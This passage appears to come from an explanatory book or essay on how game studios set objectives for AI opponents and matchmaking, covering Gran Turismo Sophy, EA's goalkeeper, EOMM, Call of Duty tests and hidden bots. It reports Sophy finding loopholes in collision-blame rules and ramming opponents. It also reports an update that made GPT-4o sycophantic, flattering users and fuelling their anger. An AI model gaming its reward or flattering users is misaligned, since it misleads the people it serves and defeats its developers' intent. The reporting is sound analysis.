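|---|---|---|---|
| Faced a copy of their own play | 34.0 | 37.3 | +3.3 (p = 0.26) |
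| Faced a copy of another player | 35.7 | 38.7 | +3.0 (p = 0.11) |

Neither change was statistically significant. Across all 12 participants, scores rose by an average of 3.2 points, just short of the usual threshold for significance (p ≈ 0.05). Everyone faced the imitating enemy second, when they had more practice. Its team also matched the player's own fighters, while the simple enemy's team was random. Either difference could have affected the scores.

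It made no significant difference whether people faced their own strategy or someone else's (p = 0.92). Smid and colleagues suggest it hardly matters whose play the model copies, but the groups were too small to show this. The true difference could plausibly be as large as 6 or 7 points in either direction.

The models copied the players' retreats much better than their attacks. "It kept escaping rather than attacking," one participant said of their own copy. Smid and colleagues think the simple enemy may have been so hard that it forced players to retreat during recording. The models would then have learned how people play when they are losing. Participants also found the imitating enemy less challenging than the simple one.

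One player who had faced a copy of another player wrote that the enemy used "the strategy I used in the first 5 rounds", only less cleverly. Most participants noticed that the enemy had become more defensive, which may have been enough for some to see their own tactics in it.

### Penalties for bad manners in *Gran Turismo*

Sony AI used reinforcement learning to build Gran Turismo Sophy, a program that drives in the *Gran Turismo* racing games. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes its reward system. Sophy earned points for progress along the track and lost points for leaving it, hitting walls or losing grip. With only these rewards and penalties, Sophy learned to follow a fast opponent rather than risk passing it. The team therefore added points for gaining on nearby cars and deducted points for losing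 ground to them.

Within a day or two of training, Sophy was faster than 95% of the players in a large database. After at least nine more days, its average lap on one track roughly equalled the best human lap on record. Teaching it racing etiquette was harder. Human judges called stewards consider the context when deciding whether a driver deserves a penalty for a collision. The game's signal to Sophy showed only that two cars had touched, not which driver was to blame.

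Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the team tried to solve this. When they penalized Sophy for every collision, it braked too cautiously and gave way to approaching cars. With a very large penalty, it pulled over, waited for everyone to pass and then drove alone.

The team next tried to penalize only the collisions that Sophy caused. They had too few examples to train a model to assign blame, so they wrote rules by hand. Sophy found loopholes in all of them. Just over a week before its first public races against champions, Sophy was crashing into opponents to push them out of the way. The testers warned that it would be thrown out for poor sportsmanship.

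For the races, the team combined a small penalty for any collision with larger penalties for more serious ones. The penalty for hitting a car from behind was proportional to the square of the difference in speed, so it was four times as large at a difference of 20 kilometres per hour as at 10. On the fastest track, Sophy also lost points for other collisions that it had probably caused, such as sideswiping a car on a straight.

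An example with invented numbers shows why the small penalty helped. Suppose passing a car is worth 8 points. A clean attempt succeeds half the time, so it earns 4 points on average, but it has a 20% chance of accidental contact. A sideways shove always succeeds and always involves contact, but the rules for assigning blame fail to count it as Sophy's fault.

| Penalty | Stay behind | Try a clean pass | Shove the other car |
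|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points if the rules blame Sophy | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 50 points for any collision | 0 | −6 | −42 |
| 6 points for any collision, plus 10 if the rules blame Sophy | 0 | 2.8 | 2 |

Sophy learns to shove under the first penalty and to stay behind under the second. Only the third makes a clean pass the best choice, even though the rules still don't recognize the shove.

How Sophy drove around other cars also depended on its training opponents. A human driver may brake slightly earlier than Sophy would, and a small bump can then send that driver off the track. Training only against copies of itself would not have prepared Sophy for this, so the team used a mixture of earlier versions and the game's ordinary AI. In later tests, versions trained only against the ordinary AI caused many collisions. Versions trained against aggressive drivers learned to avoid other cars and were not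 very competitive.

In July 2021, four copies of Sophy lost to four of the world's best *Gran Turismo* players by 86 points to 70. After the team improved it further, Sophy won a rematch in October by 104 to 52. It drove about as cleanly as the humans. On the last track of the rematch, Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

### Making Sophy suitable for ordinary players

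Sony first released Sophy in *Gran Turismo 7* in February 2023, in special races on four tracks. A player in the forum discussion *Your Experiences With GT Sophy* found one of the middle difficulty levels comfortable because the race was fairly close but winnable. The same player called the one-on-one race "brutal" and said that eventually winning it "did not feel earned".

Sophy 2.0, which became a permanent part of the game in November 2023, was deliberately weaker. "It's not superhuman, and that was the intention," Kaushik Subramanian of Sony AI said in GTPlanet's *How Sophy 2.0 is Different, and What Comes Next* (2023). Sophy 2.0 sometimes loses control in a corner or turns too late and leaves the track. The team had tried several ways to produce mistakes, such as ignoring Sophy's steering and pedal commands at random moments. This resembles the random error that West added to his snooker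 shots, except that Sophy has to recover from it.

Experts at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes the game, also told Sony AI when Sophy did something unacceptable. The researchers then worked out which part of the reward had probably caused it, changed or removed that part and trained Sophy again. Subramanian said getting Sophy's aggressiveness right was still a challenge.

Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) describes version 2.1, released in March 2025, as a shift from showing off Sophy's skill to giving players more control. Players could put Sophy in races they designed, choosing from 19 tracks and adjusting how quickly tyres wore down and fuel ran out.

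Researchers have also made it easier to change how Sophy drives. One method can make a trained Sophy drive more conservatively after as few as 100 laps of corrective data, compared with 80,000 laps for an earlier method. Another uses a language model to turn a written instruction, such as to drive fast and avoid collisions, into a reward function. Developers still have to find out which driving styles players enjoy, and Sony AI's history of the project includes no measurements of players' enjoyment.

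### Electronic Arts' goalkeeper

Electronic Arts (EA) trained a goalkeeper for its football game *EA Sports FC 25* that had to be practical for a studio to maintain. Sestini and colleagues (2026) list what game developers need from a trained opponent. It should seem authentic, so a goalkeeper should behave like a professional rather than a superhuman one. Designers should be able to control and correct its behaviour, and retraining should be fast because a game in development can change every day. The opponent also has to work alongside the rest of the game's AI and run on ordinary consoles.

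The old goalkeeper followed a large set of hand-written rules, each for a different situation. Players could see it switch abruptly from one rule to another, and developers found the rules hard to extend. EA replaced only the part that decided where the goalkeeper should stand and how fast it should move there.

*Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) describes a program trained to play as a goalkeeper. A professional goalkeeper helped design the training situations and the reward. The program earned points for catching or deflecting the ball and for staying near the line from the ball to the centre of the goal, and it lost points for jerky movement. Unlike a real goalkeeper, it didn't need to save energy, so it could stop more shots by constantly darting about. Early versions easily beat the old AI this way, but the team decided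 that smooth movement mattered more than maximum performance.

Training originally took up to four days. The game could run at only about three times its normal speed, so the program gained experience slowly. The team reduced the time to about 12 hours with several changes:

- The program practised specific situations instead of whole matches, in which a goalkeeper has little to do. It started with simple ones, such as collecting a slowly rolling ball.
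- At first, half of its examples came from recordings of the old AI. The team later removed these so that the program could surpass the old AI.
- The team periodically erased what the networks had learned and retrained them on the stored experience, which kept them from getting stuck in poor habits.

When training takes 12 hours, a developer can change the reward in the evening and try the new goalkeeper the next morning. The 2025 paper reports a longer training time of 18 to 24 hours.

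### Repairing weaknesses that players find

Players look for exploits, such as a type of shot that the goalkeeper never saves. If the goalkeeper follows hand-written rules, a programmer can fix this by adding another rule, but a trained network has no single rule to edit. EA instead creates a training situation from the exploit and trains new networks on it. Half of their examples come from the new situation and half from earlier training, so that the goalkeeper keeps its other skills. This takes 2 to 4 hours, according to the 2026 paper.

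The 2025 paper reports what happened when the team repaired three weaknesses one after another.

| Success rate | Before repairs | After first repair | After second repair | After third repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General situations | 90% | 88% | 88% | 89% |
| First weakness | 28% | 78% | 70% | 69% |
| Second weakness | 14% | 0% | 60% | 49% |
| Third weakness | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% |

Each repair improved the goalkeeper in the situation it targeted, although the third situation was so difficult that 14% was close to the best the team expected. But the first repair made the second weakness worse, and later repairs undid some of the earlier improvements. A studio that repairs the same goalkeeper all season would therefore need to keep testing the old exploits. EA has 344 tests for this purpose and adds another whenever someone finds a new problem.

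### Was the new goalkeeper more believable?

The 2026 paper reports that playtesters found the new goalkeeper more believable and human-like, and that its save ratio was 10% higher than the old one's. In the 2025 paper's test of 2,000 automated shots, the new goalkeeper saved 73% and the old one saved 66%.

The 2025 paper also describes a test with one experienced player who did not know which goalkeeper they were facing. The new goalkeeper saved 54% of the player's shots and the old one saved 48%, but a difference of this size could easily be chance over a few hundred short games. The player called the new goalkeeper "much more enjoyable to play against/with" and said scoring against it felt very rewarding.

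This praise is encouraging, but it comes from one person, and the 2026 paper gives no figures for the other playtesters' opinions. The new goalkeeper was also better at saving shots, which may have affected how people judged its behaviour. Bungie's playtesters had similarly rated tougher enemies as more intelligent. EA could check this by weakening the new goalkeeper until it saved only as many shots as the old one, then asking players which seemed more human.

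The professional goalkeeper praised the new AI for moving forward as an attacker approached, whereas the old AI waited on its line. The new AI's movements were less smooth than the old AI's, despite the penalty for jerkiness, but EA used the training method in the next game in the series.

### Moving soldiers in *Battlefield 6*

EA tested the same approach on a different problem in *Battlefield 6*, a large-scale shooter. The game's computer-controlled soldiers plan their routes on a simplified map of the ground, so they often follow rigid paths and fail to react to what is around them. Sestini and colleagues trained a replacement for the part of the AI that moves a soldier to a chosen place. Training took about two hours because up to 240 soldiers could practise at once.

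A soldier earned points for getting closer to its destination and lost points for bumping into obstacles. The reward did not take human style into account. The researchers attribute the smoother, more natural paths to the program controlling movement directly instead of following the simplified map.

They also tested whether the new movement would work with the hand-written rules for aiming and shooting. A soldier with the new movement won 11 of 20 duels against one with the old movement. This shows that a studio can replace one part of an opponent without retraining the rest. But 20 duels are too few to compare the soldiers' strength precisely, since the true win rate could be from about a third to three-quarters. The paper illustrates the more natural movement with pictures of the soldiers' paths, not with players' ratings. The new system cannot yet represent multi-story buildings or walls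 that explosions can destroy.

### Setting a play style with numbers

EA's designers have to change the reward or the training situations to get a different style. In *UBCL*, Cilan and Özgövde (2025) trained a single program that can play in many styles, without recordings of people. A designer describes a style with numbers between 0 and 1 for qualities such as aggressiveness, cooperation and movement. The program earns reward for bringing its behaviour closer to these numbers.

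For example, suppose the target is 0.8 for aggressiveness and 0.5 for cooperation, and the program scores 0.2 and 0.5. Its distance from the target is 0.6. If an attack raises its aggressiveness to 0.3, the distance falls to 0.5 and the program earns a reward. If it attacked after reaching 0.8, it would move further from the target and lose points.

The program played in much more varied ways than one trained only to win, although it matched targets for cooperation and movement less accurately than those for scoring. A studio could also measure a real player's style and have the program take over when that player disconnects. But two players with the same measurements can feel very different to play against, for example if one attacks at sensible moments and the other at random.

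### When players know the opponent is a program

Players may enjoy an opponent less if they know it is a program, even if it behaves exactly like a person. Ito found an average advantage of 0.63 standard deviations for human opponents across 25 effects from nine studies. For motivation alone, the difference was 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.65). If motivation follows a bell curve, a typical person facing a human would be more motivated than about 67% of people facing a computer.

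The smaller figure is the better guide to whether people want to play. It draws on eight of the nine studies, while the estimate for arousal comes from only two and the estimate for how positive people felt from only three. Two studies by Ravaja and colleagues supplied 14 of the 25 effects, including the five largest. Their participants actually played against either a person or a program, so differences in how the opponents played could have contributed to these effects.

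In six of the nine studies, researchers varied only what they told participants. In one, participants always played a shooter against a person, but in some games the researchers told them the opponent was a computer. Participants reported more positive emotions when they believed the opponent was human, by 0.8 standard deviations on one measure and 1.1 on another. The supposed computer was a person, so better imitation of human behavior could not have closed this gap. Some studios have tried to avoid the problem by presenting bots as people.

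The effect of this belief may depend on the game and the players. Yokoi and Nakayachi measured it in two of the studies by asking people whether they wanted to play the same opponent again. In one, the difference was equivalent to a rise from 50% for a supposed computer to about 75% for a supposed human. The other contained three experiments, two in Japan and one in the United States, and none found a clear difference.

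## Choosing opponents to keep players playing or paying

Online games can supply human opponents, so a studio doesn't always need convincing imitations of them, but it still has to decide who plays whom. Matchmaking, the automatic choice of a player's teammates and opponents, can affect the player's experience as much as a difficulty setting, because the same person may easily beat one stranger and have no chance against the next.

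Most matchmaking systems look for even matches. Researchers have also worked out how to choose opponents so that fewer players quit, and one publisher has patented a way to choose them so that players buy more.

### Ratings and even matches

To find an even match, a system has to predict who would win. Arpad Elo devised the best-known method for chess. Each player has a rating, and for two players A and B the usual formula is:

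A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400))

*R*_A and *R*_B are the two ratings. A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, so in a game without draws the expected score is A's chance of winning. If A is rated 1,600 and B is rated 1,500, A's chance is 64%.

After the game, the system corrects both ratings:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (actual score − expected score)

*K* sets how fast ratings change. If *K* is 20, A gains about 7 points for beating B but drops about 13 for losing, because a loss is further from the prediction.

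Later systems build on Elo's. Glicko also tracks how uncertain each rating is, as Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues explain in *EOMM* (2017). The uncertainty shrinks as someone plays and grows while they stay away. TrueSkill extends the method to teams. Yuksel argues in *Skill-Based Matchmaking for Competitive Games* (2024) that Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill can all produce noisy estimates and react poorly when a player's skill changes.

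Activision, the publisher of the *Call of Duty* shooters, rates players by how well they perform in a match compared with everyone else in it. Its paper *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024) explains that if the rating counted every death, players could kill themselves repeatedly to get weaker opponents, a trick known as reverse boosting. The *Homeworld* players who deleted their own ships were doing much the same thing. Activision does not publish the measure it uses.

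*Call of Duty* also puts other things ahead of skill, first a good connection and then a short wait. The system begins by looking for players of similar skill and accepts wider differences the longer a search lasts. Once it has enough players, it divides them into teams. Twelve people who joined separately can form two teams of six in 462 ways, and the program checks them all and picks the one with the smallest difference in total skill. Small differences matter, since a team of five average players and one who is better than 80% of the population beats six average players more than 70% of the time.

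Even with perfect matching, some players would have losing streaks. If every match were a coin toss, about 3% of players would lose five out of five.

### Pairing players so that fewer quit

Chen and colleagues, several of whom worked at EA, doubted that evenly matched opponents are always best for keeping people playing. In one of EA's games, they found that players' chance of stopping for at least a week depended on the results of their last three matches.

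| Last three results, most recent last | Share who stopped for a week |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | 2.6–2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

Their method, Engagement Optimized Matchmaking (EOMM), pairs players to keep the total risk of quitting as low as possible:

*M*\* = arg min over *M* of Σ [*c*(*s*_i, *s*_j) + *c*(*s*_j, *s*_i)]

*M* is one way of pairing up all the waiting players, and the sum runs over those pairs. *s*_i is the state of player *i*, which includes skill, recent results and how often they play. *c*(*s*_i, *s*_j) is the predicted chance that player *i* quits after being matched with player *j*. The best pairing, *M*\*, is the one with the smallest sum.

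One model uses skill ratings to estimate how likely each match result is, and a second estimates how likely each player is to quit after that result. A standard algorithm then finds the best set of pairs without checking every possible set.

An invented example shows how this can lead to uneven matches. Ana and Ben are strong players who have each lost their last two games, while Cal and Dee are weak players who have each won their last two. Players of equal strength have even chances, a strong player beats a weak one 80% of the time, and there are no draws. The risks come from EA's figures, such as 2.7% for a player who wins after two losses.

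| Pairing | First match | Second match | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana–Ben and Cal–Dee | 2.7 + 5.1 = 7.8 | 3.7 + 4.9 = 8.6 | 16.4 |
| Ana–Cal and Ben–Dee | 0.8 × (2.7 + 4.9) + 0.2 × (5.1 + 3.7) = 7.84 | 7.84 | 15.7 |

A skill-based system would choose the first pairing, which gives everyone an even chance, but EOMM chooses the second. Winning lowers Ana's risk of quitting by 2.4 percentage points but Cal's by only 1.2, so EOMM gives Ana an opponent she will probably beat. Cal and Dee get harder games only because they have won twice.

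Chen and colleagues also worked out when even matches are best. Suppose that only the next result affects whether people quit, and that two players have a lower combined risk of quitting after a draw than after a win and a loss. Even matches are then best if they produce the most draws. But in the EA game, about 20% of matches were draws whatever the skill gap. If only the next result mattered there, every pairing would have the same combined risk and matchmaking could not help. Any gain in that game has to come from differences in the players' histories, as it does in the example.

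### EOMM's results in simulation

Chen and colleagues tested EOMM in a simulation rather than on live players. They built the simulation from records of 36.9 million matches between 1.68 million people, and counted players as having quit if they did not play again within eight hours. They compared four methods, including one designed to choose the worst pairing, and ran 10,000 rounds for each size of waiting pool. The table gives the average number of players who kept playing after one round.

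| Method | 100 waiting | 300 waiting | 500 waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst pairing | 51.5 | 154.6 | 258.2 |
| Similar skill | 52.5 | 156.1 | 259.2 |
| Random | 51.8 | 156.1 | 259.7 |
| EOMM | 51.9 | 157.5 | 261.2 |

In pools of 200 or more, EOMM kept about 0.7% more players than matching by skill. Even the worst pairing came within 2% of it, so the choice of opponent had only a small effect on how many players stayed.

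In the pool of 100 players, matching by skill kept more players than EOMM. This is strange because EOMM minimizes the same predicted risks that the simulation used to decide who quit, so it should keep more players on average in a pool of any size. Chen and colleagues suggest that chance matters more in small pools, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance after 10,000 rounds. The gap is also larger than any of the gains in the bigger pools, which casts some doubt on those gains as well.

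They also calculate that a 0.7% gain would grow to 15% over 20 rounds. That 15% would amount to very few extra players, because only about 52% of players in the simulation continued after each round. If that rate held, about two players in a million would be left after 20 rounds.

A larger problem is that the simulated players behave exactly as the model predicts. In EA's records, people who had lost three games in a row quit more often, but they may already have been weaker or less interested players. Giving them an easy win might not make them stay, and only a live test could show whether it does.

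More recent work has the same limit. INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* argues that each match affects what players do next, so a system should plan a series of matches instead of judging each one separately. The researchers tested the idea with a model.

### Setting difficulty for the most rounds

Four of the EA researchers behind EOMM did try a similar objective on live players, in games where people work through levels alone. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games*, describe a player's progress as a map of states, each giving the current level and the number of attempts so far. After each attempt, the player moves to the next level, tries again or quits. The program sets the difficulty of each attempt to maximize the number of rounds it expects the player to play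 before quitting:

expected rounds = 1 + P(win and stay) × rounds expected from the next level + P(lose and stay) × rounds expected from another attempt

Suppose a player who wins has a 5% chance of quitting and otherwise plays 20 more rounds on average. A player who loses has a 10% chance of quitting but otherwise plays 22 more, because the level is still unfinished. Counting the current round, an easy version that the player wins 70% of the time leads to 20.2 expected rounds, and a hard version that the player wins 30% of the time leads to 20.6. The program therefore chooses the hard version. If losing made 20% of players quit, it would choose the easy version, with 19.6 expected rounds against 19.0.

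The formula counts a lost round as much as a won one, so it favours defeat whenever few enough players quit because of it. Xue and colleagues report that the method increased engagement by up to 9% in EA's games, with a neutral effect on revenue. This is stronger evidence of what people will do than a simulation, but it does not show whether players enjoyed the extra rounds.

### Activision's live test of looser matching

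The best public evidence about skill-based matchmaking comes from *Call of Duty*. In early 2024, Activision gave skill less weight for half the players of *Modern Warfare III* in North America and left the system unchanged for the other half. After a month, it divided players into ten equal groups by skill and compared the two versions.

| With less weight on skill | Most players | Most skilled tenth |
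|---|---|---|
| Returning within 14 days | Down for 90% of all players | Up |
| Quitting during matches | Up for 80% of all players | Down |
| Team Deathmatch games won by more than 30 points | Up | Up |
| Kills per minute | Down for the bottom 20–30%, little change for the next 60% | Up |

The players did not know about the test, as PC Gamer reported in *Activision secretly experimented on 50% of Call of Duty players*. Expectations were therefore less likely to affect their behaviour the way they did in the experiments with the imaginary AI.

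In its paper, Activision shows the size of these changes only in charts and concedes that the fall in returning players "may appear small". With so many players, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The company argues that small losses add up because, if the weakest players leave, the next weakest start losing more often and leave in turn, until only experts remain. That is plausible, but a one-month test could show only the first step. Activision also expects that ignoring skill entirely when choosing opponents would drive players away within a few months, but it did not test this.

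Earlier tests gave similar results. In one, Activision protected only the weakest quarter of players and loosened matching for everyone else. Over two weeks, fewer people played, more of them quit matches, and total playing time fell.

Activision also tried matching players more strictly by skill. Quit rates fell for 90% of players, but the strongest players had a worse time, and Activision did not adopt the change. A studio that cared only about reducing quitting for as many players as possible would have adopted it. Activision says it wanted a balance but does not explain how it weighed the top players against the rest. It may have wanted to be fair to the top players, or they may play and spend more than others.

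The company says it has no direct measure of fun, so it uses quitting, playing time, results and surveys. It also says that players who quit more often report less fun. The experiments with *Explorers vs Owls* found that closer matches are not always more enjoyable, but a lopsided team match lasts longer than a two-minute board game, so the losers are unhappy for longer.

### Players who want a more varied game

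Some players object that skill-based matching makes every match hard work. They have to "sweat" in a game they want to play casually, as PC Gamer puts it, and would rather mix matches they dominate with matches they lose badly. Another complaint is that players get little reward for improving if better play leads straight to better opponents. An opponent that always aims for a draw creates the same problem.

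Activision's test suggests that these players may not want what most others want. The most skilled tenth of players benefited from looser matching, and one player can dominate a match only if others lose it. But the test does not show that the critics were all highly skilled. An average player may also prefer variety and still find it easier to quit a bad match.

Activision's *Call of Duty Matchmaking Intel* (2024) argues against offering an optional playlist that ignores skill, because weak and average players would be unlikely to join it. Only strong players would be left, so they would end up playing one another anyway.

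### What happened after *Black Ops 7*

The next year, the company did much of what the critics had asked for. According to Pure Xbox's *Call Of Duty Dev Clarifies Skill-Based Matchmaking Options In Black Ops 7* (2025), most of the game's playlists at launch were "Open", meaning that the system considered skill only minimally, while a single "Standard" playlist gave skill more weight. Making loose matching the normal choice avoided the problem of an empty playlist.

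The studio also brought back persistent lobbies, which keep players together from one match to the next, so the effect of matching alone is hard to judge. *Black Ops 7 will finally ditch aggressive skill-based matchmaking* reports that PC Gamer staff who tried an Open playlist before release mostly noticed no difference.

In July 2026, the game's fifth season introduced another matchmaking system in some playlists. The company said older *Call of Duty* games inspired it. GamesRadar+'s *Activision admits Call of Duty matchmaking used to be better* reports that Open playlists remained available. When players asked how the two differed, the company said the new system balanced teams better, kept matches fuller and improved the experience for groups of friends with mixed abilities, according to Mahmoud's *Call of Duty offers ‘clarity’ on new matchmaking system*. The company did not publish a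 full specification.

A month later, the company announced that it would use the new system in the test version of *Modern Warfare 4*. When players protested, it replied with figures, which GamesRadar+ reported in *Modern Warfare 4 beta hasn't even started yet*. The company said that players of every skill level had quit less often since the fifth season began, and that the quit rate had fallen by 41% for more than half of them. It said that open matchmaking had raised quit rates by more than 32% and reduced kills by over 14%. It also reported over 50% for "Not Fun" ratings, which could mean that more than half the ratings were negative or that negative ratings had risen by more than half.

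These numbers agree with the 2024 test but are weaker evidence. The reported posts do not specify which players the company compared or how often people had quit before the change. A 41% fall could take the rate from 20% to about 12%, or from 1% to 0.6%. A new season also brings new content and returning players, who may be less inclined to leave a match. Some of the improvement could also come from better team balancing and fuller matches, without any change in how closely the system matched opponents by skill.

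Players disputed the claim that searches had become shorter, citing a YouTuber's tests. The company has records of every match, the survey answers and who received which system, while players have only their own results and whatever a few volunteers can measure. Outsiders therefore cannot check even a simple claim about waiting times with much confidence.

*Modern Warfare 4* came out in October 2026 without any playlist labelled Open. In *Does Modern Warfare 4 Have SBMM or Open Matchmaking?* (2026), the YouTuber Highton first reported that the game had no open matchmaking, then corrected himself after finding that the "Popular Modes" seemed to use it, with persistent lobbies and a wider range of opponents. Other players agreed, but a popular fan account complained that skill-based matching was "cranked up to the max".

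GAMINGbible's *Call of Duty devs slap back at players* (2026) quotes the reply of Joe Cecot, the multiplayer creative director: "I don't know if there's perfecting it." He added that the team could measure how a change affected each group of players and wanted every match to be good.

Other figures from the launch are mixed. Müller, in *Call of Duty*, reports in November 2026 that the series had a smaller share of active console players at the launch of *Modern Warfare 4* than at the launch of *Black Ops 7*, according to the research company Circana, but a larger share on the PC store Steam. About 72% of the new game's Steam reviews were positive, compared with 38% for *Black Ops 7*. *Black Ops 7* was therefore poorly reviewed despite its looser matching, and its successor's better reviews did not bring the series a larger share of console players. The games differ in too many ways for these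 figures to show what effect matchmaking had.

Some of the players Müller quotes want smaller changes, such as showing people their skill rating. Players could then see themselves improve even while their win rate stayed near half. They could also dispute the rating, which may be one reason for a studio to hide it.

### A patent for matching players to sell items

A matchmaking system designed to retain players can be adapted to increase their spending with little change. Chen and colleagues write that EOMM could maximize spending instead of retention. Activision had already applied for a patent on a related idea in 2015 and received it in October 2017.

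The patent *System and Method for Driving Microtransactions in Multiplayer Video Games* covers ways of arranging matches to get players to buy items. A program could work out that a beginner wants to be a good sniper and match them with an expert who uses a rifle that is for sale. The beginner keeps losing to the rifle, or admires it, and buys one. The program could then place the buyer in a match where that rifle works especially well, so that the purchase seems a good one and they are more likely to make another.

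An uneven match is useful here because the expert advertises the rifle and the beginner's defeat helps sell it. The easy match after the purchase also misleads the buyer, who can't tell how much of the improvement came from the rifle and how much from the choice of opponents.

When journalists reported on the patent in 2017, Activision said that a research team working separately from its studios had filed it as an exploratory idea, and that no game used it. No public evidence contradicts this. The company's 2024 list of matchmaking factors, also its own account, includes connection, waiting time, skill and controller type, but not purchases. As with EA's patent on adjusting difficulty, the patent does not show that anyone built the system, but it gave suspicious players a detailed description of how one could work.

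### Bots in beginners' matches

As EOMM's formula shows, when two people are matched, giving Ana a likely win means giving Cal a likely loss, and Cal may quit. If Ana plays a bot instead, she can win, which lowers her risk of quitting to about 2.7%, and the studio doesn't risk losing a second player.

Beginners gain the most from matches filled with weak bots. In a battle royale, around 100 players fight until one survives, so the average player wins one match in 100 and a beginner wins far fewer. If 80 of the 100 are bots too weak to win, each of the 20 people wins one match in 20 on average.

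Epic Games announced in 2019 that *Fortnite*, one of the most popular battle royale games, would include bots. Players would meet fewer bots as they improved and none in competitive modes. The makers of *PUBG*, another battle royale, announced a similar plan in 2020. But the bots join matches under ordinary-looking names, so a newcomer who has not read the announcement may well think that their first win came against 99 human opponents.

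Studios have a reason not to label their bots. In the experiments that Ito reviewed, people often responded more strongly when they believed their opponent was human, even if it was not. Labeling each bot would weaken that response somewhat. On the other hand, beginners who learn the truth later may feel foolish about a win they were proud of, and those who improve will suddenly find it much harder to win. A studio could tell newcomers that their first matches include bots without saying which opponents are bots.

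### Bots in tournaments for money

A hidden bot does more harm when the player has paid to enter. Papaya Gaming runs mobile games such as *Solitaire Cash*, in which players pay to enter tournaments for cash prizes. According to *Game Company Hit with $420+ Million False Advertising Verdict* (Mon, 2026), the company advertised that it matched players of the same skill level and called its games "totally fair and skill-based". When some players wrote online that they suspected bots, Papaya answered many of them without confirming or denying that it used them.

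Bots change how much the operator can earn from each person. Suppose five people each pay $2 to play and the winner receives $8. The operator keeps $2, or $0.40 per person. If one person plays against four bots instead, and the bots pay nothing, the operator loses $6 when the person wins and keeps $2 when a bot wins.

| How often the person wins | Operator's average profit per person |
|---|---|
| 1 time in 5, as in a fair tournament | $0.40 |
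| 1 time in 10 | $1.20 |
| Never | $2.00 |

An operator earns the same whoever wins a match between real players, but when the opponents are bots, it earns more each time the customer loses, and it controls how well the bots do. It also has a reason to let customers win sometimes, because people who never win will stop paying. Skillz, a rival that sued Papaya, told the jury that Papaya's bots made sure users "never won too much", as Weld reports in *Mobile Game Co. Lied About Reliance On Skill, Jury Told* (2026).

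Skillz said at the trial that $4.7 billion of the $6.7 billion in winnings Papaya advertised went to bots, according to Bloomberg Law's *Skillz Seeks $700 Million at Trial For Papaya’s Gaming Bots* (2026). In Skillz's account of the evidence in GamesBeat's *Skillz (now Firy) wins $719M judgment against Papaya Gaming*, this happened between 2021 and 2024, and Papaya had 13 million bots and roughly 11 million human players.

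In April 2026, the jury found that Papaya's advertising was false and awarded Skillz $420 million in damages. In late July, Judge Denise Cote ordered Papaya to give up $719 million in profits. PocketGamer.biz's *Court orders Papaya Gaming to pay Skillz $719m in false advertising case* reports that this sum replaces the jury's award and that the court rejected Papaya's challenges to the verdict. Regulatory Oversight's *When Skill-Based Isn't* (2026) reports that Papaya must also pay $10.1 million in legal fees.

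The money goes to Skillz, a competitor that won because Papaya's false claims had drawn customers away from it, and not to the people who paid to enter the tournaments. Those players may bring their own cases, and the law firm Perkins Coie's *Skillz v. Papaya Gaming* explains an argument they could use. Paid contests of skill can be legal where gambling is not, but if the operator decides when its bots win, skill no longer determines the result and the operator acts like a casino. The jury decided a claim about advertising, so that argument still has to succeed in a separate case.

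Skillz had earlier sued AviaGames, another maker of cash-prize games, making similar allegations about bots. According to GamesBeat's *Skillz wins $420M judgment in lawsuit against Papaya*, Skillz won about $42 million and later settled for $80 million. That judgment concerned Skillz's intellectual property, so it is weaker evidence that customers were deceived than the Papaya verdict is. Skillz has also sued a third company, Voodoo.

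Papaya's false promise made its bots unlawful. A company that openly offered solitaire against a computer for money would deceive nobody, though it might need a gambling licence.

### What retention counts and what it misses

Retention is a useful proxy for enjoyment because a studio can measure it for every player without surveying anyone, and people who hate a game usually stop playing it. Quitting halfway through a match is an even clearer sign that a player is unhappy, because something in that match probably caused it. Activision's looser matching made most players quit more often and return less, probably because most of them were having a worse time.

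Players who keep coming back are not necessarily enjoying the game. People also return to finish a set of rewards, play with friends, use things they have bought or win back money they have lost. After a bad match, someone may play another to avoid ending the night on a defeat. Papaya's customers kept entering tournaments partly because they believed something false about their opponents, and a retention figure would count each of those entries as a success.

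Retention also counts some good outcomes as failures. In EOMM's simulation, nearly half the players "quit" after each round, but many of the real people behind those figures had presumably enjoyed a game and stopped for the day. A player who finishes everything she wanted to do and recommends the game to a friend looks the same in the data as one who left in disgust.

The length of time measured also matters. Activision looked at whether players returned within 14 days, while EOMM's model covered the next eight hours. A system that always gave players an easy win after two losses might do well on both measures and still bore them within a year, once they noticed the pattern.

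Surveys can fill part of this gap, and Activision says its own surveys support its use of quit rates. But quit rates may become a less reliable sign of enjoyment once a system chooses opponents to reduce quitting. A player who stays in ordinary matchmaking has usually had a good match, but under EOMM, Ana may stay because the program found her someone weaker to beat. The studio would have to ask both her and Cal whether they enjoyed the match.

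## The same choice of objective in AI assistants and tutors

The developers of a chatbot that helps people write letters share the game designer's problem, even though the chatbot has no opponent to beat. They want the person to be better off, but no program can measure that directly from a conversation. So they use proxy metrics much like those of game studios, such as how people rate the answers, how long they stay and whether they come back.

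These chatbots run on language models, programs that learn to write from large amounts of text. Developers usually train the models further with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores often depend on human feedback, so a model can learn whatever people reward.

### Thumbs-up as a target

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT assistant. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it pleased users at the expense of honest help. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On April 28, the company began restoring the previous version.

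OpenAI combines several reward signals in training. This update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believes its changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

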